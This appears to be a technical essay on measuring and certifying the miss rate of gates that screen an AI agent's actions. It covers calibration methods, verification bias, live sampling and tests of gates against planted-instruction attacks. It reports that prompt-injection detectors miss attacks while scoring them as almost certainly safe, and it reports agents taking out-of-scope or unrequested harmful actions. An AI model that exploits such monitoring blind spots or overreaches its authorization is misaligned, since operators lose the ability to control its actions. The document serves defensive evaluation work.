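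Not all the approvals in Yan's study were mistakes. Most people allowed the assistant to phone the airport, and someone who knowingly approves that call has authorized it. The actions were also milder than the commands in Anthropic's experiment, and the prompts described them in plain language. In the third group, people saw a prompt only if their rule was "ask", which removed many of the strictest decisions from the count, so the 67% can't be fairly compared with the figures for the other two groups. If we also count actions that ran or stopped automatically, 60% of the overreaching actions in the third group went through.

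### Chow's rule with an imperfect reviewer

A fallible reviewer also changes when a gate should ask. If the reviewer catches a share d of dangerous actions and never refuses a harmless one, the expected cost of asking rises from C_A to C_A + q·(1 − d)·C_M. Asking is most useful where allowing and blocking cost the same, so it can be worthwhile only if

d > C_A·(C_M + C_F) / (C_M·C_F)

If a missed dangerous action loses 500 minutes, a false block 5 and a review 1, asking is worthwhile only when the reviewer catches more than 20% of dangerous actions. If the reviewer catches 13.6%, the gate should never ask, and should block every action with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If a false block loses 20 minutes instead of 5, the required catch rate falls to about 5%, and asking this reviewer is worthwhile for some actions. An operator should therefore measure how many dangerous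 actions its reviewers catch before deciding how often the gate asks. It can do this by slipping staged dangerous actions into their normal queue, with a safeguard that prevents these actions from running.

### Misses that abstention never reaches

Abstention helps only with dangerous actions the gate is unsure about. In the invented example, three dangerous actions score 0, and to catch them the gate would have to abstain on every harmless action it doesn't block.

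Such confident misses can make up most of a classifier's failures. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for three published prompt-injection detectors on ordinary data, then tested them on several other kinds of attack. The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%, but the detectors' average confidence that the missed attacks were safe was always at least 0.99. A rule that escalates doubtful cases would have caught almost none of these attacks.

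Overall calibration, which compares stated probabilities with actual frequencies, doesn't reveal this problem when attacks are rare. One detector had a calibration error of 0.06 on attacks and harmless texts together, but 0.91 on attacks alone. A gate that applied Chow's rule to the detector's probabilities would have allowed most of those attacks without abstaining. Evaluators should check calibration separately on dangerous cases.

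Yan saw a milder version in a program that sorts an agent's tools by consequence, so that a user can ban a whole category, such as deletion. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools that a user's ban should have covered. Passing its low-confidence results to the user reduced this to 11% but raised unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%. The program's confidence was low enough to trigger a question for only 3 of the 120 tools.

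A report can list the score of every miss and the share of harmless actions the gate would have to escalate to catch it. If that share is very high, moving the threshold isn't a practical fix. The gate then needs another source of information, such as a second model that receives different inputs, or a fixed rule that always escalates certain commands.

### Refusals counted as blocks

Sometimes a gate abstains by accident. A language model may refuse to answer, run out of time or return text that the gate can't read. How the product handles the missing verdict can determine the measured miss rate.

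The stronger model that Yang and colleagues tried in Claude Code's gate is an extreme case. Claude Code counts refusals as blocks, so the model's refusals cut misses from 10 to 1 of 24 out-of-scope actions but raised false blocks from 23 to 134 of 224 authorized ones. The second stage did not correctly identify any dangerous actions.

The same 23 refusals on the out-of-scope actions produce different miss rates depending on how the product handles a refusal. The miss rate is 4% if refusals block the action, 100% if the action goes through anyway, and about 87% if refusals go to a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions. Blocking is the safest default, but it would have stopped most of the authorized work in that test.

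Evaluators should count missing verdicts in their own column, for both dangerous and harmless actions. They should report the miss rate under the product's actual rule and the miss rate among the dangerous actions on which the model reached a verdict. This test had only one such action, and the first stage allowed it.

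## Setting a threshold with a guarantee

The binomial bound on a miss rate assumes that the evaluator fixed the gate before testing it. If the evaluator also uses the test cases to choose the threshold, the gate will fit those cases better than new ones, and the bound can be far too low.

Suppose a gate has a separate threshold for each of ten tools, and the team has ten dangerous actions per tool. For each tool, the team sets the threshold at the lowest of the ten danger scores, so the gate blocks all 100 actions. With no misses in 100 cases, the usual upper bound on the miss rate is 2.95%. But an eleventh dangerous action from the same tool is equally likely to take any rank among the eleven scores. It has the lowest score one time in eleven, and the gate then allows it. The true miss rate is therefore about 9% on average, three times the bound. A test on 100 new dangerous actions would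 probably have revealed the problem.

### Four roles for the data

To avoid this, an evaluator divides the labelled cases into four sets.

| Set | Use |
|---|---|
| Training | Fit the classifier, or write its prompt and examples |
| Tuning | Compare models, prompts and settings, and choose among them |
| Calibration | Set the threshold, once everything else is fixed |
| Final test | Measure the finished gate once |

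Uddin and colleagues used 55% of their data for training and 15% for each of the other sets. For an action gate, the percentages matter less than the number of dangerous cases in the calibration and final test sets. All cases from one template should go into the same set.

The methods below give a guarantee from the calibration set alone, as long as their assumptions hold. A final test can reveal a failed assumption or a mistake, such as applying the threshold to the wrong version of the classifier. But it requires dangerous cases that could otherwise be used for calibration. A team with only 60 dangerous cases may do better to calibrate on all of them, because two sets of 30 would each support only a weak claim.

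### Conformal risk control on dangerous cases

Conformal risk control uses the ranking argument from the ten-tool example to set a threshold. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) presents the method for many kinds of error. For the miss rate of a gate that blocks every action scoring at or above a threshold, the method has four steps.

1. Choose the average miss rate to tolerate, and collect n dangerous actions that nobody has used for training or tuning.
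2. Score them with the finished classifier and rank the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Find the largest whole number k for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than the tolerated rate. This is the number of calibration misses to allow.
4. Set the threshold at the score with rank k + 1, so that at most k of the calibration cases fall below it.

The gate allows a new dangerous action only if its score is among the k + 1 lowest of the n + 1 scores. If every rank is equally likely, then

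expected miss rate ≤ (k + 1) / (n + 1)

With 19 cases and no misses allowed, the expected miss rate is at most 1/20, or 5%. With 99 cases, the evaluator can allow four misses and keep the same 5% bound. With 18 cases, the bound is 5.3% even with no misses allowed, so the only threshold that meets a 5% target is one that blocks every action.

The evaluator sets the threshold without using any harmless actions, then measures the false-block rate on them afterwards. That rate can be very high.

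The method also works when misses have different weights. The evaluator adds up the weights of the missed calibration cases, adds the largest possible weight for the unseen action, and divides by n + 1. Suppose a catastrophic miss has a weight of 20, any other miss has a weight of 1, and a tenth of dangerous actions are catastrophic. Limiting the weighted loss to 5% of what it would be with no gate then takes at least 137 calibration cases, compared with 19 if all misses had the same weight.

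The guarantee requires that the loss never rises as the gate becomes stricter. The miss rate meets this condition, because lowering the threshold can only turn misses into blocks. The share of errors among decided actions may not meet it, because that share can rise when the gate abstains more often. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) explains that the guarantee follows because, under this condition, the threshold calculated without one of the cases is at least as strict as the one that all the cases together would require.

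### An average guarantee and a 95% guarantee

The 5% in the example is an average over many possible calibration sets, but an operator usually has only one. An unlucky set may contain no dangerous actions with low scores, which leaves the threshold too high for as long as the gate is in use.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the distribution of the true error rate across calibration sets. If the number of misses, k, is fixed in advance, the chance that the true miss rate is above 5% equals the chance of seeing k or fewer misses in n independent cases when the rate is exactly 5%. With 19 cases and k = 0, this chance is 0.95^19, or about 38%.

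| Dangerous cases | Misses allowed | Average miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 5% | 38% |
| 99 | 4 | 5% | 44% |
| 999 | 49 | 5% | 48% |
| 59 | 0 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| 181 | 4 | 2.7% | 4.9% |

The first three rows meet a 5% target for the average miss rate, and the last two give 95% confidence that the true miss rate is no more than 5%. With 181 cases, the average target would allow eight misses, compared with four under the 95% confidence rule.

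With an average guarantee, a larger calibration set makes the true miss rate exceed its target by less, though not less often. With 19 cases, one calibration set in 20 gives a true miss rate above 14.6%. With 999, the true rate is usually between about 4% and 6%.

The case counts in the last two rows are the same as for the ordinary binomial bound, even though the same cases now also set the threshold. The bound still holds because the evaluator set only one threshold and chose the number of allowed misses before seeing the scores. In the opening example, the team set ten thresholds but calculated the bound as if it had set one.

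An average guarantee may be enough for a company that calibrates hundreds of gates on separate data and cares about its total losses. An operator with one gate in front of a production database should use the 95% version. Uddin and colleagues make a similar argument for safety-critical systems, because controlling the average still allows frequent violations in individual deployments.

### Learn then Test

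Some gates have more than one setting, such as one threshold for blocking and another for asking a person. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests, for each combination of settings, the hypothesis that its error rate is above the limit. The evaluator approves a combination only if the calibration data reject that hypothesis.

For a miss rate, the p-value is the probability of seeing as few misses as were observed, or fewer, if the true rate were exactly at the limit. The evaluator can divide the 5% among the combinations, as with separate categories of danger, but it is often more efficient to use fixed-sequence testing, which tests them in a fixed order, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. The evaluator has to choose the order without looking at the calibration data, and usually goes from strictest to most permissive.

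Here is an invented example with 181 dangerous cases, a 5% limit on the miss rate and a single threshold.

| Block from a score of | Misses | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.0001 | Pass |
| 20 | 2 | 0.005 | Pass |
| 30 | 4 | 0.049 | Pass |
| 40 | 5 | 0.107 | Fail, so stop |
| 50 | – | – | Not tested |

The gate can use a threshold of 30.

With a single threshold, this is the same as the 95% rule above, except that the evaluator picks the candidate thresholds in advance. The method is more useful when the error rate can rise or fall along the sequence. The evaluator still has to stop at the first failure, even if a later combination might pass. An evaluator who doesn't know where the good combinations are can start at several points in the sequence and divide the 5% among them.

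Learn then Test can also enforce two limits at once, such as a 5% miss rate and a 10% false-block rate. A combination must pass both tests, each at the full 5% level. The guarantee covers every combination that passes, so the operator can use the same calibration data to choose the one with the fewest false blocks.

### Guarantees on errors among decided actions

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) introduces selection with guaranteed risk, a method for classifiers that can abstain. It limits the selective risk, which is the classifier's error rate on the cases where it does not abstain.

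The method ranks the calibration cases by the classifier's confidence and runs a binary search for the lowest confidence at which the classifier may answer. At each step it calculates a binomial upper bound on the error rate among the cases above that threshold. If the bound is below the limit, the search lowers the threshold so that the classifier answers more cases. Otherwise it raises the threshold. With m cases the search takes about log₂(m) steps, so the method divides the permitted chance of a wrong bound by that number. For 1,000 cases and 95% overall confidence, each of the ten steps gets 0.5%. If the classifier makes no errors, supporting a 5% limit then takes 104 answered cases, instead of the 59 needed for a single test.

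On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed an error rate below 1% with 99.9% confidence while still classifying about 78% of the images. This is a strong result for image classification, where every error counts the same.

The same guarantee can be worthless for an action gate. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a gate that allows everything has a selective risk of only 0.1%. With one error in 1,000 calibration actions, the upper bound on that risk is about 0.7%, so the method would certify this gate at almost full coverage under a 2% limit.

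In principle, a strict enough limit on selective risk also limits the miss rate. But if the gate decides nearly all actions at this prevalence, a 5% miss rate means one miss in 20,000 decisions. Showing with 95% confidence that errors are this rare would take about 60,000 decided actions without an error, whereas limiting the miss rate directly would take 59 dangerous actions without a miss.

| Method | Error it limits | Type of guarantee |
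|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control on dangerous cases | Miss rate | Average over calibration sets |
| Binomial rule with k fixed in advance | Miss rate | Chosen confidence, such as 95% |
| Learn then Test | Any error rate the evaluator specifies | Chosen confidence |
| Selection with guaranteed risk | Errors among decided actions | Chosen confidence |

The names of these errors can be misleading. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applies Geifman and El-Yaniv's method to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra. It calls the error that the method limits "the miss rate among accepted predictions", but this is a selective risk because its denominator is the number of accepted predictions. Readers of a gate's certificate should check whether the error rate is divided by the number of dangerous actions or the number of decided actions.

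### When the threshold blocks everything

Ray's July 2026 test of 23 judge models shows how a shortage of dangerous cases can make a guarantee useless. Ray repeatedly split the data in half, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. Each half had only 17 or 18 malicious instructions, while a 5% miss-rate target requires at least 19. Every model's threshold was therefore "block all", however good the model was. Blocking everything meets the target with a miss rate of zero, but it also lets no work through.

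At a 10% target, the rule produced usable thresholds for most of the models but still allowed no calibration misses. Allowing none contributed to the Gemma-2-9B result mentioned earlier, a miss rate of 1.0% with 78% of harmless instructions blocked (interval 66% to 90%). If no two instructions had shared a score, the average miss rate would have been about 5%. It was lower, probably because many instructions had the same score, and a threshold at that score blocks all of them.

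At a 20% target, Gemma's measured miss rate was 13.8%, but the upper bound was 26.4%. Ray tried four targets on each model, for 92 combinations. In 24, the gate blocked everything, and in 26, the upper bound was within the target. In the other 42, the measured miss rate met the target but the upper bound did not.

A better classifier can meet the same guarantee with fewer false blocks. Ray also calibrated four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on a set of 60 tool calls. At a 10% target, the average miss rate was below 7% for all four, but the smallest model blocked every harmless call, the next smallest blocked 58% of them, and the two largest blocked 3% and 4%. At a 5% target, all four blocked everything because this set was also too small for that target.

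If the threshold comes out as "block all", the operator can collect more dangerous cases from new templates or accept a higher miss rate. The gate could also send the actions to a person instead of blocking them, but the end-to-end miss rate then depends on how often that person approves dangerous actions.

### How likely is a certificate?

In *Available Guardrails* (September 2026), Priye, Wang and colleagues studied how often a calibration set of a given size can certify a system that actually meets its target. They call this frequency the availability of a certificate.

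Their target is precision among decided cases, meaning one minus the selective risk, not the precision of a gate's blocks. The next table shows how many decided cases each group needs for an 80% chance of getting a certificate, with a 90% precision target and 95% confidence that every certificate issued is correct.

| Groups certified separately | True error rate | Decided cases needed per group |
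|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

With one group, at most 11 of the 179 cases may be errors. Going from one group to fifty raises the number of cases per group only to 450, but raises the total to 22,500. The true error rate matters much more than the number of groups, because 9% is only one percentage point below the 10% limit.

The same calculation applies to the miss rate of a gate with a fixed threshold if all the cases are dangerous actions. A team whose gate misses 5% of each kind of danger would need 22,500 dangerous actions to certify fifty kinds separately at a 10% limit. Few teams will have that many, so most will have to combine some kinds.

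When groups are combined, a low overall miss rate can hide a group in which the gate misses every dangerous action. If 4% of dangerous actions expose secrets and the gate misses all of those but no others, its overall miss rate is 4%, which meets a 5% limit. Priye and colleagues advise keeping a group separate when the distinction matters for legal or fairness reasons, even if merging it would make a certificate easier to get. The team should also choose the groups on separate planning data, since groups that look good on the calibration set may do so by chance.

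One of their examples is a system that decides whether to execute a language model's function calls. It could certify 79% of the calls with an 80% precision target, but only 17% with a 90% target. A call counted as correct if the model had chosen the right function and arguments, so these figures don't measure how many dangerous calls the system would allow.

### Exchangeability

The ranking argument depends on a new dangerous action's score being equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. This holds if the new action and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the joint probability of their scores. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable.

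A miss-rate guarantee requires only the dangerous actions to be exchangeable, so it still holds if only their prevalence changes. A guarantee on errors among decided cases can fail when prevalence changes. Priye and colleagues tested a classifier that sorts requests to a virtual assistant and can abstain. They calibrated it for 90% precision when about 6% of requests fitted none of its categories. When that share rose to 30%, precision fell to 75%.

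Several ordinary changes can break exchangeability for a gate:

- A new tool brings dangerous actions that the calibration set doesn't contain. If they make up 10% of all dangerous actions and the gate misses every one, a 5% miss rate becomes 14.5%.
- New users may phrase requests more vaguely, which makes it harder for the classifier to tell what they authorized.
- A new agent model may make different mistakes. If it no longer makes the obvious ones, the remaining dangerous actions will tend to have lower scores.
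- The gate can itself change what the agent proposes. In one comparison, Ray ran an agent on 389 tasks with and without a gate. Planted instructions took over the agent on 34 tasks only without the gate, but on 5 others only with it. Calibration cases collected without a gate may therefore differ from the actions a working gate sees.

Cases from one template are not exchangeable with actions from a new template, so the template should be the unit of calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues similarly treat each medical image as one case, whose loss is the share of a growth's pixels that the software misses. For a gate, each template's loss can be the share of its cases that the gate allows. With 30 templates of 20 cases each, a 5% target for the average loss permits 11 misses among the 600 cases. Treating all 600 as independent would permit 29.

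### What recalibration can restore

If the mix of dangerous actions has changed but nothing else has, the evaluator can reweight the old calibration cases. Suppose 80 of 100 cases are deletions and 20 are permission changes, but the two are now equally common in use. Each deletion then gets a weight of 0.625 and each permission change a weight of 2.5, so missing one permission change counts as much as missing four deletions. Reweighting requires a good estimate of the new mix, and it can't help with a tool that has no calibration cases.

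Priye and colleagues tried reweighting after the change that had cut precision to 75%. With exact weights, precision rose to 93.5%, but the classifier decided only 45.5% of requests. With estimated weights, precision rose to 86.7%, still below the 90% target, and the classifier decided 68.7% of requests.

Reweighting doesn't work when the right answer changes but the input looks the same. For a gate, this could happen when a test database becomes the production database. The same command gets the same score as before but is now dangerous. Priye and colleagues simulated such a change by turning some of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors. When they changed 5% of those answers, calibrating on new labels restored precision to 91.3%, and the classifier decided about half the requests. When they changed 10%, they could not certify any threshold.

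A change to the classifier is easier to handle than a change in the actions. A new model or prompt invalidates the old threshold, but the evaluator can rescore the existing calibration cases and set a new threshold. This is valid as long as the cases still resemble current use and nobody used them to develop or choose the new version.

New tools and new kinds of mistakes require newly labelled dangerous actions. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the miss rate on a new tool is at most 5%, the team needs at least 59 independent dangerous actions from that tool. Until then, the gate can block the tool's actions or send them to a person, but the team can't guarantee the miss rate if the gate allows any of them.

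## Checking the miss rate in live use

A miss-rate guarantee holds only while the dangerous actions in live use stay exchangeable with the calibration cases, so an operator has to keep checking the miss rate after launch. Reviewing the log of blocked actions won't reveal misses, because a miss is a dangerous action that the classifier allowed.

In the earlier example with a million actions, the gate blocks 830 dangerous ones and allows 170. Suppose the team reviews everything the gate blocked and learns of 10 misses from user complaints. The team then knows of 840 dangerous actions, 10 of which got through, and may report a miss rate of 1.2% when the true rate is 17%.

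Medical statisticians call this verification bias. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives the example of a screening test that detects 80 of 100 ill people. Doctors check the diagnosis of everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of those who test negative. They find all 80 detected cases but only 2 of the 20 missed ones, so the test seems to detect 98% of cases (80 of 82) instead of 80%. A meta-analysis cited in the Catalog of Bias entry *Verification bias* found that a bowel-cancer test had a pooled sensitivity of 70% in studies with this bias and 36% in studies without it.

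Precision and the false omission rate escape the bias, because each concerns only actions with one verdict. The evaluator can therefore estimate them separately and combine them. If the gate blocks B actions and allows A, then

recall = B × precision / (B × precision + A × false omission rate)

In Alonzo's example, 2 of the 83 people checked after a negative result were ill. Applying that share to all 830 negative results gives 20 missed cases and a sensitivity of 80%, which is the true value. In a real study of a heart scan, the same correction lowered the estimated sensitivity from 74% to 24%.

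The correction assumes that cases were selected for checking based only on recorded facts, such as the test result. A random sample of allowed actions meets this condition, but misses reported by users don't, because users are much more likely to complain about a harmful action than a harmless one.

### Reviewing a random sample of allowed actions

Lawyers call this kind of review an elusion test. In a US lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of documents and hand over the relevant ones. As the law firm Sidley describes the test, the party reviews a random sample of the documents that its search terms missed or that it had judged irrelevant. Elusion is the share of relevant documents among all those left behind, which is the same as the false omission rate.

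In a 2023 patent case reported by FindLaw, one company sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents it had not handed over and found two that it should have. That suggests about 490 such documents in total, with an upper bound of about 1,550. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. A false omission rate of 2% would be far too high for a gate, so there is no special reason to use that sample size here.

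Suppose a gate has allowed a million actions, and a reviewer checks 3,000 of them at random and finds none dangerous. The zero-miss bound on the false omission rate is 0.1%, which still allows for up to about 1,000 misses among the million actions. If the gate blocked 830 dangerous actions over the same period, the lower bound on recall is only 830 / 1,830, or about 45%.

| Allowed actions reviewed, none dangerous | Upper bound on misses | Guaranteed recall | Chance of this result with 170 misses |
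|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 1,000 | 45% | 60% |
| 10,000 | about 300 | 73% | 18% |
| 30,000 | about 100 | 89% | 0.6% |

As with the 59-case plan, a good gate will often fail a test that allows no misses. A gate with 170 misses has 83% recall, but 82% of the time it would fail the 10,000-action test for 73% recall. In *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, Dimm makes the same objection to such tests in law. A no-miss test that Dimm sets up to require 70% recall rejects more often than it accepts unless the true recall is above 94%.

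Estimating the number of misses is better than insisting on none. Two dangerous actions in a sample of 10,000 would suggest about 200 misses, with an upper bound of about 630 misses and a lower bound of 57% on recall.

Recall estimates from small samples also tend to be too high. In an example from Webber's *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), the true recall is 25%, but estimates based on 100 documents from each side average 31%. Webber also points out that developers who may report the estimate without an interval have an incentive to use a smaller sample, because it is less likely to include a miss and more likely to show perfect recall.

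Three details of the review affect the result:

- The sample should come from every action that ran, including those that fixed rules let through and those that a person approved. Otherwise it says nothing about the end-to-end miss rate.
- Reviewers should see blocked and allowed actions mixed together, with the verdicts hidden. Dimm warns that someone who reads only left-behind documents may judge borderline ones differently, and in a test that tolerates no misses a single borderline label can reverse the result.
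- The 830 is an estimate too, unless someone has checked every blocked action. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling the documents marked relevant as well, because a sample of the left-behind documents alone can overestimate recall.

### Sampling some actions more heavily

If allowed actions are sampled evenly, the reviewer spends most of their time on file reads and other actions that are almost certainly harmless. The usual remedy is stratified sampling, in which the evaluator sorts the allowed actions into groups (strata) by danger score and reviews a larger share of the high-scoring ones. The evaluator then weights each dangerous action found by one divided by its chance of review, so an action with a one in ten chance counts as ten.

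Here is an invented example with the same million allowed actions and the same 3,000 reviews.

| Danger score | Allowed | Reviewed | Weight | Dangerous actions found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| Far below it | 980,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier missed an estimated 120 dangerous actions and blocked 830, so its estimated recall is about 87%. If the reviewer had found one dangerous action among the 1,000 low-scoring ones, it would have counted as 980 misses, raising the estimate to 1,100 misses and lowering recall to 43%.

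Finding no misses in the lower stratum is therefore weak evidence. There could still be up to about 2,900 misses there, which would put recall at about 21%. An even sample of 3,000 with no misses guarantees recall of at least 45%. Stratifying by score gives a more precise estimate if most misses score just below the threshold, but an even sample gives a better guarantee if they could score anywhere below it. An operator can't assume that most misses score just below the threshold, because the prompt-injection detectors that Biswas tested rated the attacks they missed as almost certainly safe.

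The same instability occurs in medical studies. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe a hypothetical study of 500 patients in which finding one missed case instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also calculate that one missed case would have reduced the corrected sensitivity in a published study of a cervical-cancer test from 100% to 70%.

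When an audit finds only one miss, the estimated error rate can be low just because that miss happened to have a low weight. In *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), an audit of a model that looks for mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, reviewers found one miss among 28 reports the model had marked negative. That miss had a weight of 4.9, while the other 27 reports had an average weight of about 55. The estimated false omission rate was 0.3%, but a second miss with an average weight would have raised it to about 4%.

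*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has sampled content at Pinterest every day for more than a year. An item's chance of selection depends on how many people saw it and on a risk score, but every item has at least a small chance. Using the score raised the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold. In the paper's simulations, making the chance of selection proportional to the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with proportional selection.

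Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, suggest a more cautious design that gives each stratum reviews in proportion to its size, then favours suspicious cases within it. On a set of tumour records, with 50 labels, this combined method was 1.65 times as efficient as plain random sampling, while favouring suspicious cases without strata did slightly worse than random sampling. On a set of handwritten digits, however, the version without strata did better than the combined method. These tests measured a classifier's overall error rate, and the lowest rate was 0.44%, many times the false omission rate of a typical gate.

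When a heavily weighted miss turns up, the first step is to check the label. Dobi and colleagues send the most influential violations to an expert before they accept that a rise is real. The next step is to review more actions from the same stratum as the miss. Reviewing another 9,000 low-scoring actions would reduce the weight in the example from 980 to 98.

### From single actions to whole sessions

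A miss rate describes one dangerous action, but an operator usually wants to know about a whole session or a month of work. Write q for prevalence, b for the end-to-end miss rate and H for the number of actions. A given action is a miss with probability qb. If actions are independent, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − qb)^H

| Prevalence | Miss rate | 100 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
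|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% (no gate) | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 1.7% | 16% | 82% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 17% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

Taneja and Weber give a starker example. If 0.5% of an agent's actions fail, 1,000 unattended actions will produce five failures on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.3%. Their 0.5% is a share of all actions, so it corresponds to qb, not to the miss rate. If the miss rate were 0.5% and one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 actions would be only 0.5%.

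The formula assumes that misses are independent, which is a strong assumption because an agent that has misunderstood its task may propose several dangerous actions in a row. Suppose misses come in bursts of five. At a miss rate of 17%, the average number of misses per 1,000 actions is still 0.17, but only about 3% of sessions of that length contain any, compared with the 16% the formula gives. The formula then overstates how many sessions contain a miss and understates how many misses each of those sessions contains. The average number of misses, H·q·b, is correct whether or not misses are independent, and the chance of at least one miss can never exceed it.

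An operator can use that fact to split a session's risk budget over its steps. The chance of a miss in a session stays at or below 5% if the risks of the individual steps add up to no more than 5%. An even split over 1,000 steps allows 0.005% each. If at most one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a miss rate of 5% meets this limit. If the operator can't put a limit on how common dangerous actions are, the miss rate itself has to be 0.005%. Even conformal calibration, which gives a weaker guarantee that holds only on average, needs 19,999 dangerous cases to reach that target.

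Ray shows that calibrating on whole sessions avoids dividing the budget by the number of steps. Each session counts as one case, and it fails if any dangerous action in it gets through. Someone has to label every action in the calibration sessions, and those sessions have to resemble ones that run with the gate switched on.

### Why logged actions cannot settle the live rate

That last condition is hard to meet, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next. The agent may stop, ask the user, find a safe route or try something worse. A log recorded without a gate contains none of these reactions.

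Ray proves that better analysis can't close this gap. Two agents can behave identically without a gate, and so have the same logs and classifier scores, but respond differently when a gate blocks their first dangerous action. One ends its work safely, and the other proposes a new dangerous action. No method that uses only those logs and scores can distinguish the two agents, so none can determine how safe an agent will be with the gate.

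Logs from a period when a person approved every action have a similar weakness. Taneja and Weber note that if the reviewer was rejecting the bad actions, a log with no failures is evidence about the reviewer. The operator needs to know the failure rate without the reviewer.

The direct approach is to run the agent on the same tasks with and without the gate, in a sandbox, and compare the outcomes. Ray did this in July 2026 with 949 episodes per condition, in which attackers had planted instructions in the material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 45 episodes without the gate and in 4 with it. The agent completed 25.4% of its tasks without the gate and 18.0% with it. Some of that loss brought no gain in safety, because task success also fell from 26% to 16% in the 560 episodes where no attack succeeded even without the gate.

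In the separate rerun of 389 tasks, five attacks succeeded only when the gate was on. Ray takes these as proof that blocking can steer an agent into a different harm. That is plausible, but chance may explain some of them. The first ungated run produced 45 successful attacks on the same tasks and the second produced 38, so results vary between runs even when nothing has changed. Running the ungated condition twice on each task would show how many outcomes flip by chance. The gate's overall benefit is much too large for chance to explain.

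### What flagged sessions can show

Live sessions are more realistic than a sandbox, but the results depend heavily on how the evaluator selects the sessions. In the comparison mentioned earlier, Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious unrequested harm, meaning a severity of at least 7 out of 10, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tried.

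All of these sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so comparing the two modes also requires knowing how often each mode's sessions are flagged, which Anthropic doesn't report. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions would be both flagged and seriously harmful. Auto mode would have the higher rate of such sessions whenever its sessions were more than 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones.

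Harmful sessions that the systems never flagged are missing, which is verification bias again. If the systems recognize some kinds of harm better than others, and the two modes tend to produce different kinds, the comparison could be wrong in either direction. Sessions in auto mode may also run longer, which would give each one more opportunities for harm. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

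The result does support the narrower claim that, in those two months, a flagged session with manual approval was more likely to contain serious unrequested harm than a flagged session in auto mode. With a random sample of all sessions, flagged or not, Anthropic could compare how often harm occurs in each mode. To learn whether the mode causes the difference, Anthropic would have to assign modes at random instead of letting users choose.

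### When to test again

Regularly sampling allowed actions is useful but slow to reveal a change in the miss rate. With 170 misses per million allowed actions, a monthly sample of 3,000 has a 40% chance of containing at least one miss. If the number of misses triples, that chance rises only to 78%, so a single month's result is weak evidence of whether the rate has changed. Four other signals should prompt a new test.

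The first is a change of model, in either the gate or the agent. In a footnote to its comparison of auto mode with Codex, Anthropic says that OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer the week before, which could change the results. After such a change, the evaluator can rerun a private test set within hours. The model that labels the samples also needs to be checked. Dobi and colleagues retest theirs on every update. When the risk score used for sampling changes, they calculate the estimate with both the old and new scores, and the two estimates should agree within sampling error.

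New tools are another reason to retest, and new permissions, such as a password for the production database, are too, even if the tool list stays the same.

Monitoring drift in the classifier's scores is easy because it requires no labels. The operator can compare each week's scores, block rate and abstention rate with those from the calibration period. But when one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the scores of all the dangerous actions could fall sharply and barely change the overall distribution. Separately tracking the scores of blocked actions that a reviewer has confirmed as dangerous can help detect such a fall. If these scores move closer to the threshold, the scores of other dangerous actions have probably fallen below it.

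Reported incidents can show that a claimed miss rate is too low, but they can't confirm the claim because many misses go unreported. Suppose a team claims a miss rate of at most 1% and a prevalence of one destructive action in 1,000, or at most 10 misses per million actions. If users report 20 confirmed misses in a million actions, one of the two figures is almost certainly too low, unless many of the reports share a single cause. The team can also use each incident to write new templates for the next test and add the original case to the development data.
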